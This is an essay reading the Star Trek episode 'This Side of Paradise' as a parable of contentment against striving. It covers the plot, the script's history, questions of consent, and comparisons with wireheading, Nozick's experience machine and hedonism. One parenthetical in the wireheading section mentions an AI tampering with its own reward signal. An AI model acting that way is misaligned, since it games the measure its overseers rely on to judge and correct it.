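# Star Trek's "This Side of Paradise" as a parable of contentment and striving

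## What happens in the episode and how it was written

"This Side of Paradise" is an episode from the first season of *Star Trek*, the American science-fiction television series about the crew of a starship, the USS Enterprise. NBC first broadcast it on 2 March 1967. D. C. Fontana wrote the script from a story that Jerry Sohl had begun, and Ralph Senensky directed. The crew visit a planet where plant spores have given a group of colonists perfect health and lasting contentment, but have taken away nearly all their ambition. The ship's captain, James Kirk, believes that human life needs striving, meaning effort towards goals not yet reached, and he drives the spores out of everyone. The story is useful as a parable because the spores do their hosts no obvious harm. The hosts are healthy, friendly and happy, so anyone who objects to the spores needs a reason other than suffering.

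Two of Kirk's officers matter almost as much as he does. Spock, his second-in-command and science officer, is half human and half Vulcan, and Vulcans suppress emotion in favour of logic. Leonard McCoy is the ship's doctor.

### The plot

The crew of the Enterprise arrives at the planet Omicron Ceti III expecting to find the settlers of a farming colony dead. The planet is exposed to Berthold rays, a form of radiation unknown when the settlers left Earth. The rays begin to destroy human tissue after about a week of exposure, and the settlers have been there for three years. Kirk takes a landing party down to look for remains, but the colony's leader, Elias Sandoval, greets them and explains that the radio broke and nobody there knew how to fix it.

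The landing party soon notices other oddities. Sulu, the ship's helmsman, and an officer named Kelowitz find no animals, although the settlers brought livestock. Another crewman reports that the colonists have planted little more than they need to feed themselves. McCoy examines the colonists and finds them all in perfect health, with even childhood injuries gone. Sandoval's medical record lists scarred lungs and a removed appendix, but McCoy finds that his lungs are unscarred and his appendix is there. When Starfleet, the service that operates the Enterprise, orders Kirk to evacuate the colony, Sandoval calmly refuses to leave and dodges the question of why the animals died and the people did not.

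Spock is the first to get the answer, through Leila Kalomi, a botanist in the colony who loved him on Earth six years earlier, when he could not love her back. Sandoval asks her whether she would like Spock to stay and live as they do. "There is no choice, Elias," she replies. "He will stay." She leads Spock to a flowering plant without telling him what it does, and it sprays him with spores. He doubles up in pain, recovers, and tells her that he loves her. When Kirk next reaches him by communicator, Spock answers idly and then stops answering. Kirk finds him hanging from a tree branch, grinning.

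The spores then spread quickly through the crew. Spock leads the landing party to more of the plants, which spray Sulu and Kelowitz. McCoy succumbs too, and sends about a hundred plants up to the ship by transporter, the device that moves people and cargo between ship and surface in moments. The ventilation system carries the spores to every deck. Uhura, the communications officer, wrecks all her equipment except the short-range link to the planet so that Kirk cannot call Starfleet, then goes down to join the others. When Kirk tells a crewman queuing for the transporter that this is mutiny, the crewman politely agrees.

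Kirk goes back down to argue with Spock and Sandoval, gets nowhere, and returns to an empty ship that he cannot fly alone. There a plant he had flung across the bridge in anger sprays him. He calls Spock, says he understands now, and goes to pack. In his safe he finds one of his Starfleet medals, which troubles him. At the transporter, with his suitcase already on the pad, he cannot bring himself to abandon the ship. His frustration turns to rage, and the contentment vanishes.

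Kirk concludes that violent emotion destroys the spores, and decides to test this on Spock, who is strong enough to kill him. He lures Spock aboard the Enterprise with a story about moving equipment, meets him with a metal pipe in his hand, and insults his parents, his species and his love for Leila until Spock attacks. Spock is about to smash a piece of furniture over Kirk's head when he stops, free of the spores. Leila comes up to look for Spock and finds him changed, and her grief destroys her own spores.

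Picking a fight with each crew member and colonist would be impractical, so Kirk and Spock build a transmitter that sends a signal too low to hear through the communicators of the crew on the planet. The signal makes people irritable, fights break out across the settlement, and the spores die. Sandoval, who now regrets the idle years, agrees to leave, and the Enterprise carries the colonists away. On the bridge, Kirk wonders whether people were ever meant for paradise, and Spock says that on the planet he was happy for the first time in his life.

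### What the spores do

Spock explains the science while still under the spores' influence. The plants drifted through space until they reached Omicron Ceti III, where they thrive on the Berthold rays. Each flower holds thousands of microscopic spores, which stay there until they can enter and live in a human body. They shield the body from the radiation and repair it. According to Memory Alpha, the *Star Trek* fan encyclopedia, they can even regrow missing organs. They also bring what Sandoval calls peace of mind. Spock mentions only human hosts, which would explain why the rays killed the livestock, since the animals had no spores to protect them.

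The spores change what people want but leave their perception, memory and intelligence intact. People who carry them stop caring about rank, orders and any work beyond what they need to live, but they are not sedated or confused. Spock can still reason well enough to explain the spores' biology. Leila remembers her old love for him, and McCoy remembers how to make a mint julep. Uhura can still plan well enough to disable exactly the equipment that would let Kirk call for help, and Sandoval evades Kirk's questions with some skill.

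The spores also undo Spock's habit of self-restraint. "I love you," he tells Leila, and then, "I can love you." The second sentence suggests that the feeling, or at least the capacity for it, was there before the plant sprayed him. Spock is the only character who finds the first exposure painful. When Leila points out that it did not hurt the colonists, he answers that he is not like them.

Strong emotion destroys the spores, and anger is only the most convenient kind. Kirk frees himself through frustration at his own desertion, Spock through fury, and Leila through grief. Emotion may also keep the spores out. Kirk escapes the spray that hits Sulu and Kelowitz, and he records in his log that he does not know why. Senensky later put a page of the shooting script online, and one viewer took it to mean that Kirk's anger at Spock had protected him. On screen, it looks more as though the spores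 missed him.

When Kirk's signal cures the colonists by killing the spores, it also removes their only protection from the rays. They must then leave within days or die, so the cure does not give them back a free choice between staying and going.

Critics disagree about the relationship between the spores and the colonists. John Kenneth Muir's *Star Trek Week This Side of Paradise* (2013), on Reflections on Film and Television, calls the spores parasites and suggests the colony may be a trap. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek This Side of Paradise Review* (2013) calls the relationship symbiotic and credits the episode's writers for not inventing a hidden health risk that would make Kirk's decision easy. The dialogue favours the second view. The spores get somewhere to live, the hosts get health and protection, and nobody in the story discovers any physical harm. If the spores do harm the colonists,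 it is by reducing what they try to do.

### From Sohl's spores to Fontana's

Sohl delivered his first treatment, "Sandoval's Planet", on 15 June 1966, according to the production timeline in *This Side of Paradise (episode)*, a detailed fan-written entry. A revised outline in July was titled "Power Play", and by September Sohl had a full script called "The Way of the Spores". After two more drafts in October, Fontana started again with her own outline, dated 16 November. It is the first document in the timeline titled "This Side of Paradise", a phrase from Rupert Brooke's poem "Tiare Tahiti" that F. Scott Fitzgerald had already used for a novel. Fontana wrote two drafts in December, the producer Gene L. Coon wrote the final one, and revisions continued until 4 January 1967, the day before filming began. Because at least three people worked on the script, it would be rash to read any single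 line as one author's statement.

Sohl later described his starting point in an interview that the m0vie blog reproduces. He had been thinking about spores that lie dormant, like yeast, until something wets them, and he imagined a person swallowing some and turning peaceful and loving. He called it "a psychedelic kind of thing" and summed up the premise as "everyone on the Enterprise takes LSD". His account is the best evidence that the episode began as a story about drugs.

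His memory of the rest is less reliable. In the same interview Sohl takes credit for the idea of letting Spock be a loving human being, but according to *The Star Trek Compendium*, a reference book on the series, the lover in the early drafts was Sulu. He had a medical condition that would have forced him out of Starfleet if the spores had not cured it, and his illness gave him the will to pursue Leila. Sohl also admits that he has forgotten the ending, then guesses that anger and adrenaline defeated the spores, which is what happens in the broadcast episode. In the early drafts, according to the *Compendium*, the antidote was either a particular blood type or alcohol, and Kirk cured Spock by forcing liquor down his throat. Sohl seems to have been remembering the finished episode at least as much as his own script.

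Fontana's account fits the *Compendium* better. Gene Roddenberry, the creator of the series, had lost two story editors in the first season, and he offered her the post if she could rescue the script. In 2001 she told Muir, as he relates in Reflections on Film and Television, that she had found two faults in it. The love story should have been Spock's, because the spores could reach the emotions he suppressed. Sohl had also put the plants in a cave, so people could stay safe by not going in. Fontana spread the plants across the planet, and she got the job. Sohl disliked the rewrite enough to use the pseudonym Nathan Butler in the credits.

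Whatever Fontana's reasons, both changes altered what the story is about. Without the spores, Sulu would have gone back to an illness and the end of his career, so he had a medical reason to keep them. Spock is physically healthy and gains only happiness and the ability to show love, so his case raises the question of contentment's value more directly. A person would have had to choose to enter the cave, much as a person decides to take LSD, but in the broadcast version almost nobody chooses to be exposed. Leila leads Spock to the plant without warning him, and the ship's ventilation spreads the spores to the crew.

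The new antidote, anger, may matter even more. Having the right blood type is a matter of luck, and liquor only counteracts one chemical with another, but anger comes from something a person cares about. Kirk's comes from his attachment to the ship. Without the change to anger, his recovery could hardly serve as an argument for striving.

### A drug or a ruler

The *Compendium* also describes early drafts in which the spores were far more powerful than on screen. They formed a communal intelligence, let the people they possessed link minds telepathically, and could bring the dead back to life. A surprise ending revealed that they were conscious, benevolent beings who had never meant to act against anyone's will. IMDb's *This Side of Paradise* has the same information in nearly the same words, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

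The idea of a shared mind may have outlasted the switch from Sulu to Spock and been cut afterwards. TV Tropes' *Trivia / Star Trek S1 E24 "This Side of Paradise"* lists a deleted scene in which Spock tells Kirk that the spores communicate telepathically with the people they inhabit, and another in which Leila says that nobody has ever resisted. TV Tropes is a fan site, so the list deserves some caution. A trace of the idea remains in the broadcast dialogue, when Leila tells Spock that he now belongs to all of them and they to him.

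Without the telepathy, the spores in the broadcast episode seem more like a drug than a ruler, because no one hears commands from them. The m0vie blog's reviewer contrasts the colony with the society in "The Return of the Archons", an earlier episode in which a ruler called Landru imposes a collective will. The reviewer points out that Omicron Ceti III has no secret police and that everyone there can do as they like.

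The comparison with a drug is imperfect. The carriers cut off the ship's communications and bring a hundred doses aboard for their friends, which people on a drug do not usually do. They act as though they had a common plan, and it is unclear in the script whether the plan comes from the spores or from happy people who want company. McCoy's question to Kirk, "Who wants to counteract paradise, Jim boy?", fits either explanation.

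### The ranch

Sandoval describes the colony as a return to a less complicated life, with few machines and no vehicles or weapons. The m0vie blog's reviewer sees this as very clearly a portrait of the hippie movement, down to the vegetarian diet. The wooden farm buildings support that reading, but the production used them out of necessity. In *This Side of Paradise*, an essay on making the episode, Senensky (2010) recalls that the production had neither the money nor the time to build a colony. The only existing site they found was a ranch owned by Disney, which looked nothing like the future. So the team reasoned that the settlers might have modeled their colony on early America. "It had to be; there was no other choice," he writes of the idea.

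That weakens any argument from how the colony looks. The dialogue is harder to judge because revisions continued until just before filming. Sandoval's speech about the simple life may have been in the script before anyone saw the ranch, or somebody may have added it to explain the barns. The report about the scanty planting is better evidence of what the writers meant, because it concerns how little the colonists try to do, which doesn't depend on the style of the buildings.

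The episode's best-known image of contentment also came about partly by chance. The script set Kirk's discovery of the changed Spock in an open field. Senensky disliked how it looked, noticed a promising tree limb fifty yards away, and moved the scene there.

When a reader asked him whether the story was a comment on the drug culture, he replied that he might have read that somewhere, but nobody had discussed it at the time and it had played no part in his thinking. Fontana did not mention drugs either when she explained her changes to Muir. Sohl's starting point was LSD, but there is no sign that the people who finished the episode had it in mind.

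## Who in the story is better off without the spores

Kirk makes his case against the spores in a few lines. When Sandoval tells him that the colonists have no need or want, Kirk answers, "We weren't meant for that," and adds that people stagnate if they have no ambition and no desire to be more than they are. Sandoval says they have what they need. "Except a challenge," Kirk replies. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

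1. People who have no unmet wants stagnate.
2. Stagnation is bad for them, even if they are content.
3. So paradise, where nobody has an unmet want, is bad for people.

The claim that people without wants stagnate is nearly true by definition if "stagnate" only means that they stop trying to change anything. The colony fits that claim well enough, since the settlers plant what they eat and little more. But the colony is a poor test of stronger claims, such as that comfort makes people idle, because the spores suppress ambition directly as well as meeting people's needs. Kirk is evidence against the idea that comfort makes people idle. As a commenter on Reactor's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2015) points out, he comes from an Earth without poverty, where he could spend his life on a beach, and he chose duty anyway.

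Kirk never argues for the other premise, that stagnation is bad for people. He comes closest on the bridge at the end, when McCoy says that this is the second time man has been thrown out of paradise. Kirk objects that this time they walked out on their own. He says that maybe people have to struggle and claw their way up, and that instead of strolling to the music of the lute they "must march to the sound of drums." The speech is good, but it only restates the premise tentatively and gives no reason to believe it.

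*TOS 25* (2012), by trekkie21, complains that the script never makes clear why idle contentment is bad, and argues that people who believe they have all they need do have it, whatever anyone else tells them. Star Trek Reviews also complains that the downside is missing.

More sympathetic critics have tried to explain why the colonists are better off without the spores. Reflections on Film and Television's *Star Trek 50th Anniversary Blogging* (2016) argues that the struggle to reach the next summit defines the human species. That may be so, but war is characteristic of the species too, and it doesn't follow that people are better off with it. Wagner and Lundeen go further in *Deep Space and Sacred Time*, a book about *Star Trek* as American myth that the m0vie blog quotes. In their reading, the series treats perfection as "a project of becoming" and holds that perfection conceived as a finished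 state harms the person, the society and the species. On this view, people have a responsibility to the growth of their species. This is more of a reason than Kirk offers, but the colonists owe that responsibility to others, so they could fail in it and still be better off with the spores.

Kirk could also have made a practical argument. The commenter on Reactor suggests that a colony with no surplus food could starve after a bad year, or decline so placidly that nobody noticed. Even someone who cared only about happiness would have to count that against the spores. But the commenter also notes that trouble might well break the spores' hold. That would expose the colonists to the rays, though with plants all over the planet they could presumably get another dose. So the danger is real but uncertain, and in three years nothing of the kind has happened.

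### Sandoval and Spock

Sandoval supports Kirk's argument better than Kirk does. While the ship transmits its irritating signal, Sandoval tries to give McCoy a new job, reasoning that a colony in perfect health doesn't need a doctor. McCoy knocks him down, and the fight frees both men from the spores' influence. "No accomplishments, no progress," Sandoval says. "Three years wasted." The colonists had wanted to make the planet a garden. McCoy tells him they could relocate if they want, and Sandoval says he would like to get on with the work they set out to do.

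Sandoval's judgment is the strongest evidence for striving in the episode because it rests on his own standard. Kirk didn't have to persuade him that the garden mattered. Sandoval had spent a year in space to create it, then stopped caring about it for three years.

The philosopher David Kyle Johnson is unconvinced by Kirk's view. CounterPunch quotes at length from his chapter "Destroying Utopias: Why Kirk is a Jerk", in Wiley-VCH's *The Ultimate Star Trek and Philosophy*, in order to dispute it. Johnson asks whether the colonists hadn't already made their garden. They probably hadn't, since a few fields that feed 150 people fall well short of the planet-wide garden they planned. He also asks why people who want a simple, happy life shouldn't have one, which is harder to answer. Sandoval can't settle that for everybody. He starts to say what he would like, then corrects himself to "we'd",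 but nobody asks the other colonists. They are also an unusual group, because people who leave Earth to build a farm from nothing presumably like a challenge. Sandoval's regret shows that losing your aims is bad for you if you still hold them on reflection, but it doesn't show that contentment is wrong for everyone, as Kirk maintains.

Sandoval is also the best reply to the episode's harshest critic. Eruditorum Press' *One morn a Peri at the gate/Of Eden stood disconsolate* calls the episode "utterly immoral" because, on its reading, the story treats simple communal living and love as temptations, and duty, technological progress and suffering as the proper business of life. Yet the cured Sandoval wants to go back to building a farming colony and shows no interest in a starship or a city. The criticism fits Kirk's closing speech much better than it fits the plot, because his talk of clawing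 and marching leaves little room for people who want a quiet farm.

Spock is the strongest case for contentment. After explaining why they are all better off without the spores, Kirk remarks that Spock has said little about the planet. Spock answers that he has little to say, "except that for the first time in my life... I was happy." Senensky calls this line his favorite moment. The line is persuasive because Spock is free of the spores when he says it, and because he says it to Kirk right after that speech. The episode ends without a reply from Kirk.

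Spock had also grown under the spores, in a way Kirk ought to approve of. He tells Leila that he had never stopped to look at clouds or considered the beauty of a rainbow, though he could explain exactly why one appears. Reactor's *Star Trek Re-watch* (2009) observes that he had never fully belonged among Vulcans or humans, and that the colony gave him a place. When the spores die, one of the first things he tells Kirk is "I don't belong anymore."

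In the later Reactor review, Keith DeCandido objects that the joyful Spock is "not really Spock anymore", because the change is too quick and too mindless. He has a point, since Spock drops his duties without thinking. Still, the capacity to love Leila seems to have already been his own. A commenter on the same review thinks it is a mistake to judge Spock by his happiness, since that applies a human standard to someone who lives as a Vulcan. But Spock himself brings up happiness after he is cured.

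Spock still refuses when Leila begs him to return to the planet. He says that he has a responsibility to the ship and to the man on the bridge, and that if there are "self-made purgatories" then everyone has to live in them. These are reasons of duty, and he never claims that life on the Enterprise is better for him. The word "purgatories" suggests that it isn't. His refusal therefore doesn't support the premise Kirk most needs, that stagnation is bad for the person who stagnates.

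### Leila and Kirk

Leila loved Spock before the spores and still loves him after them, but he could return her love only under their influence. The cure takes that away, along with her home, and gives her nothing she had asked for. DeCandido argues that she had already lost the man she wanted, because the qualities she fell in love with vanished when the plant sprayed him. That may be too simple, since her complaint about the Spock she knew on Earth was that he couldn't even put his arms around her. The stronger objection to her happiness is that she got it by exposing him to the spores without giving him a choice. Even so, her loss is real, and on the evidence of the episode she is worse off without the spores.

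Kirk is the only person who frees himself without help. In *Star Trek Flashback* (2026), drheimlich attributes this to a sense of duty so consuming that it somehow breaks the spores' hold, and finds his "immunity" rather convenient. A commenter on Reactor offers a less heroic explanation, that the plants were depriving Kirk of what he most wanted, command of a starship. Either way, one of his wants outlasted the spores, so Sandoval is wrong to think that they always leave people with nothing to want. Kirk's escape also complicates Wagner and Lundeen's claim that utopia drains people of the drives that lead to change and traps them until somebody else intervenes. Nobody intervened directly for Kirk, though a medal he had been given and kept in his safe helped prompt his escape.

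All this makes a convincing case that paradise would have been bad for Kirk, but not that it would have been bad for everyone else. About 430 people serve on the Enterprise, and he is the only one we see turn back at the transporter.

### Whose judgement to trust

Sandoval defends his three years on the planet while he carries the spores and condemns those same years once the spores are gone. Philosophers would call his earlier satisfaction an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person has because their mind has adjusted to their circumstances. Aesop's fox has one when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. It seems natural to discount the infected Sandoval and believe the cured one.

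But the cured Sandoval's opinion has outside causes too, so if outside influence is enough to discredit a preference, it also discredits his ambition. He forms the opinion moments after the signal has provoked him into a fistfight, when he is in a poor mood to judge the past three years of his life. His belief that a life needs accomplishments also has a cultural source. A Thorneloe University document, "Modern Interpretations of the Lotus-Eaters", compares the colonists with the people in Homer's *Odyssey* who live on a plant that makes visitors forget their homes. It connects the episode's verdict on the colony with the Protestant work ethic of American society, which demanded constant development and dominance over nature. By that standard, the colonists had failed because they produced only what they needed.

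Experience doesn't break the tie either. The infected remember their old lives, and the cured remember the spores, so each has tried both.

A better reason to trust the cured is that they disagree with one another. Under the spores, a doctor, a helmsman and a communications officer all give up their life's work within hours, without weighing it up. After the cure, Sandoval misses his work, Leila misses Spock, and Spock feels the pull of the planet but still turns it down. These responses fit their different lives, which suggests that the cured are at least thinking about their own situations. The argument isn't conclusive, because people under the spores might also agree if the spores really were good for everyone, just as everyone welcomes the end of a toothache. Anyone who trusts the cured also has to trust Spock when he says that he was happy for the first time in his life, even though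 Kirk would like a different answer.

### Infection and cure without consent

Many of Kirk's defenders object less to stagnation than to the fact that Spock and the crew never agreed to carry the spores. One commenter on Reactor writes that "tender force is still force" and quotes lines cut from the script in which Spock tells Kirk that the spores "want a body". Those lines would have made the takeover harder to excuse.

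This objection holds even if there is nothing wrong with an idle life. Another commenter there argues that the episode mixes up two ideas, that mind control is bad and that subsistence is bad, and wishes Kirk had said that a paradise is dubious if people's personalities must change before they can live in it. That would have been a better closing speech, because it explains what was wrong with Leila's treatment of Spock without criticizing unambitious farmers.

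It would also have been an awkward speech for Kirk, because nobody agreed to the cure. He provokes Spock and then the colonists into it, although Sandoval has plainly refused to leave. Kirk's claim that they walked out of paradise on their own is true of Kirk and hardly anyone else. The m0vie blog's review also counts the spores as victims, since Kirk and his crew "essentially hate an alien life form to death."

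A listener to the *Star Trek* podcast Mission Log offers the best defence of the signal. The listener argues that people came under the spores' influence without knowing the spores existed, so it was right to separate them from the spores and then let each person decide, with a clear mind, whether to go back. But Kirk never asks the colonists whether they want to go back, even though they had a few days before the rays would harm them, long enough to choose between the ship and another dose. McCoy lets Sandoval choose where to live next, but doesn't offer a return to the spores.

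The CounterPunch article argues that Kirk had no need to ask, because Starfleet had ordered him to evacuate the colony and nobody could guarantee that the spores would stay benign or keep working. The colonists might build up a tolerance, as happens with some prescription drugs. This caution is reasonable and may justify the evacuation by itself. However, Starfleet gave the order before Kirk knew the spores existed, and three years of perfect health are some evidence that they were safe. Adults can also accept a risk if they understand it and are in a fit state to decide. The defence also has nothing to do with striving, since it would apply equally to a colony of people who worked constantly.

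Kirk has a stronger claim on his crew than on the colonists, as a comparison with Homer helps to show. Great Books Guy (2022) and several other viewers make the same comparison. In the *Odyssey*, a few of Odysseus's sailors eat the lotus and lose all desire to go home, and he drags them, weeping, back to the ships. They are his men, in the middle of a voyage, and the others need them to row. Kirk's crew have also taken on duties to Starfleet and to each other, and he can't fly the ship without them, so he has reason to bring them back however good the planet is for them. The colonists have no such duties to him. Odysseus leaves the lotus-eaters themselves where he found them, but Kirk sets out to save the colonists from themselves, as another Mission Log listener puts it.

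## Whether the spores are a form of wireheading

Before the plant sprays him, Spock already has a name for what Leila is describing. He calls it "a happiness pill", a phrase that the m0vie blog picks out, and tells her that such a thing is impossible. Philosophers and futurists have argued at length about whether it would be a good thing if it were possible. They often call it wireheading, which means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on the brain, instead of by changing anything in the person's life. (AI researchers also use the word for an AI that tampers with its own reward signal, which is a separate problem.)

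These writers rarely mention "This Side of Paradise". The clearest exception is Jason Eberl, co-editor of the Wiley-VCH book that contains Johnson's attack on Kirk. His own chapter lists the episode among science fiction's versions of the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, and takes the moral to be that people aren't meant for a purely hedonistic life. Others cite different *Star Trek* stories. Alexey Turchin, who writes about global risks, cites "The Game", from a later series. *Hypotheticals* (Cassius, 2025), a post on a forum for admirers of Epicurus, uses "The Menagerie", in which aliens offer a paralysed captain the illusion of a healthy life. There seems to be no published debate about whether the spores count as wireheading, so the rest of this section compares the two.

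### The rat and the lever

The idea of wireheading goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rats pressed it again and again. Turchin writes that they died of exhaustion unless the experimenters stopped first, but his account is not very reliable, because he also credits the paper with showing that rats will press a lever for cocaine until they starve, and Olds and Milner were testing electricity. The deadly version of the story did become popular in fiction. In Larry Niven's novels and stories, according to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, people with a pleasure implant usually die because they neglect their basic needs.

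Human cases are rare. Turchin quotes a 1986 medical report by Portenoy and colleagues about a woman with electrodes in her brain to treat severe pain. One of the electrodes also produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

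Almost none of this happens on Omicron Ceti III, where one exposure to the spores is enough and nobody goes back to the flowers for more. The woman's heart raced when she turned up the current, but the spores improve the colonists' health, and Sandoval even grows back his appendix. The colonists live and eat together and Spock falls in love, whereas she withdrew from her family. The colonists also grow enough food to live on, which Niven's addicts would never do.

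The people cured of the spores don't behave like addicts either. The blog post *What's Wrong With Being a Wirehead* (2013) describes a hypothetical withdrawal so painful that the wirehead would try to die. In the episode, Sandoval starts planning his next farm within minutes of his cure. Leila is heartbroken, but over Spock, and she doesn't ask for another dose.

The spores resemble wireheading in that the hosts' contentment depends little on events. The hosts know what is going on around them, yet even a mutiny doesn't trouble them. At least some of that day's events would alarm a happy person without spores. The spores also fit the definition of wireheading, since they produce satisfaction directly. But the hosts are a poor match for the rat, because grief can't switch off an electrode, while a great enough loss can overcome the spores, as it does when Leila grieves.

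### Wanting and liking

Olds and Milner's rats pressed the lever because they wanted the current, but that doesn't show they enjoyed it. Later work by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated wanting a thing from liking it. They studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. The rats stopped seeking food, even to the point of starvation, but still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Jeff Kaufman concludes that a person might badly want more stimulation without enjoying it. The woman who begged her family to take the device away may have been partly in that position.

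The spores seem to do roughly the reverse, removing some of the hosts' wants without making them like things any less. Spock even likes clouds and rainbows a good deal more than before. McCoy still wants a mint julep, Leila still wants Spock, and all of them want their friends to join in, but they lose long-range wants, such as a career or a planet-wide garden.

Kirk's complaint about stagnation concerns only the wants that people lose under the spores. If liking and wanting depend on partly different machinery in the brain, then something could in principle increase liking without changing wanting, and Kirk raises no objection to that.

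### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers whether they would plug in for life if neuropsychologists could give them any experience they desired. They would think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They could choose their experiences in advance from a large library, but once inside they wouldn't know that they were in the tank.

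Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and he holds that someone who has been in the tank for a long time isn't any particular kind of person, neither brave nor kind, because they never act. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

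The first and third reasons have little force against the spores. The planet is real, the colonists really farm it, and Spock really lies in the grass with Leila, who really loves him. "The Menagerie" is much closer to Nozick's tank, because the captain's health there exists only in his mind.

The wish Nozick describes, to be a certain kind of person, applies better to the spores, though in a changed form. Infected people do have definite characters. Sandoval is hospitable and rather sly, and Spock is tender. But the spores, not the people themselves, have determined those characters. Nozick also imagines a "transformation machine", which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. He doubts that people would be content with this either, because they also want to make a difference in the world through their own actions. Spock may have become someone he had always half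 wished to be, but Sandoval would hardly have chosen to become someone who had given up on his garden.

Eberl explains the comparison differently. He faults the experience machine for leaving people with no unsatisfied desires and no striving to change or grow. That describes the colony well, but it is a strange description of the machine, which could be programmed to simulate ten years of struggle over a novel. The machine can supply the feeling of striving without any real achievement, whereas the colonists live in the real world but strive very little. A person could therefore object to either one without objecting to the other.

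Eberl also borrows a principle from Patrick Lee and Robert George, two philosophers in the natural law tradition, who hold that pleasure is good only if it comes with a fulfilling activity or condition. They give the example of a sadist, whose enjoyment doesn't improve his life. But love is surely a fulfilling activity, and health a fulfilling condition, so much of the pleasure people feel under the spores passes this test. Eberl's verdict on the colony is even harder to defend given the rest of his chapter, most of which defends leisure. He follows the philosopher Josef Pieper, who praised a "lingering gaze" on creation and thought modern people worked too much. By that measure, Spock's new interest in clouds is an improvement. Eberl could answer that Pieper's leisure is meant to develop the mind, and there is little sign of that in the colony. That is a fair reply about the colonists, but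 a less convincing one about Spock.

### Whether people just prefer the life they have

People's refusal to enter the experience machine is supposed to show that they value reality, but it might only show that they dislike giving up the life they know, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to suppose they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave it.

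| What De Brigard told people about their real life | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security jail | 87% |

If most people cared greatly about living in reality, most should have left, at least for Monaco, but half stayed. The prison result is weaker evidence, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell, whatever they were used to.

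In 2014, the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo bias. When he gave people something like Nozick's original question, more than four in five refused the machine. He then asked others to choose between the machine and reality for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in each and had enjoyed the machine half far more. Neither option was the stranger's status quo, and respondents weren't choosing for themselves. Their answers split almost evenly. That is poor support for Nozick, but it doesn't vindicate hedonism, the view that how good a life is for a person depends only on its pleasure and pain. If all the respondents had been hedonists, nearly all of them should have picked the machine.

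These surveys compare illusion with reality, so they don't show whether a contented life is better than a striving one. They do bear on how much to trust what infected and uninfected people think of the spores. Kaufman remarks that someone who doesn't want wireheading now might want even more strongly to continue it after trying it. *What's Wrong With Being a Wirehead* makes the same point more bluntly, saying that nothing is wrong with it, or not enough, "if you're already a wirehead." So an infected colonist's refusal to leave is weak evidence that the spores are good for him, and the crew's horror before infection is weak evidence that they are bad.

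Sandoval's two verdicts fit this pattern, since each time he approves of the state he is in. He may still be right the second time, but a preference for the status quo would have led him to the same verdicts. That preference can't explain Spock's verdict, because he speaks well of a state he has left and refused to return to.

### Whether happiness is enough

If hedonism is true, there is little wrong with the spores beyond Leila's heartbreak and the risk of a failed harvest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues against hedonism in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

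He thinks full value needs both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it, so he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a locked room that nobody ever saw. He accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but points out that this doesn't make happiness their only reason. If he takes a painkiller while writing a post, he values being rid of the headache for its own sake and also because it helps him write. A hedonist has to show that happiness is the only thing that ever counts for its own sake, which is much harder than showing that it nearly always counts.

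By this standard the colony does better than the pill, because its friendships are real and people enjoy them. But it has almost no science, and it does badly on freedom, which Yudkowsky also values. He cares whether people became happy by their own efforts, which hardly anyone on Omicron Ceti III did, and he says that a hidden puppet master would make the outcome worse even if nobody ever found out.

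A commenter on his post suspects that the pill wouldn't work, because the mind would look for its accomplishment and find none. The spores avoid this problem by removing the wish to have accomplished anything. Sandoval looks for accomplishments only after he is cured, and he finds that he has wasted three years.

A hedonist could reply that Yudkowsky is reporting his own tastes, and Weijers's respondents suggest that plenty of people don't share them. A better reply, because it doesn't depend on hedonism, is that people can be lastingly happy without losing their motivation.

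The British philosopher David Pearce has defended that position for three decades. In *The hedonistic imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposes to abolish suffering biologically in three stages. The first would add dopamine-producing neurons to the brain's reward circuitry and weaken the feedback that restrains it. The second would strengthen serotonin, which he associates with calm, and the third would use gene therapy to remove the genetic basis of suffering permanently. If Berridge and Robinson are right about what dopamine does, Pearce's programme begins by increasing people's drive, which the spores take away. He also wants moods to keep varying, though all would be pleasant, so that people would still have a reason to prefer one course of action to another.

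*Wirehead Hedonism*, a page from Pearce's website, argues that the pleasure-crazed rat has given people a disastrously wrong picture of the options. It also claims that among humans only the depressed self-stimulate compulsively. That looks too strong, since the woman in the 1986 report was being treated for pain. But the larger complaint is fair, because a rat with one lever and nothing else to do is a bad model of a person whose ordinary mood has improved.

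A further obstacle is that good moods fade. *Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, describes how people drift back to a personal set-point of happiness even after major events, because the brain's own feedback pulls them there. Lasting bliss requires changing that feedback, and Gómez-Emilsson looks for a way to do so that leaves people sane. He also distinguishes fast euphoria, which is excited and ecstatic, from slow euphoria, which is relaxed, on the grounds that they make people behave differently. The spores apparently solve the fading problem, since the colonists are as content after three years as Spock is after an hour. But the spores produce nearly all slow euphoria, and colonists who felt the fast kind might have been busy planting their garden.

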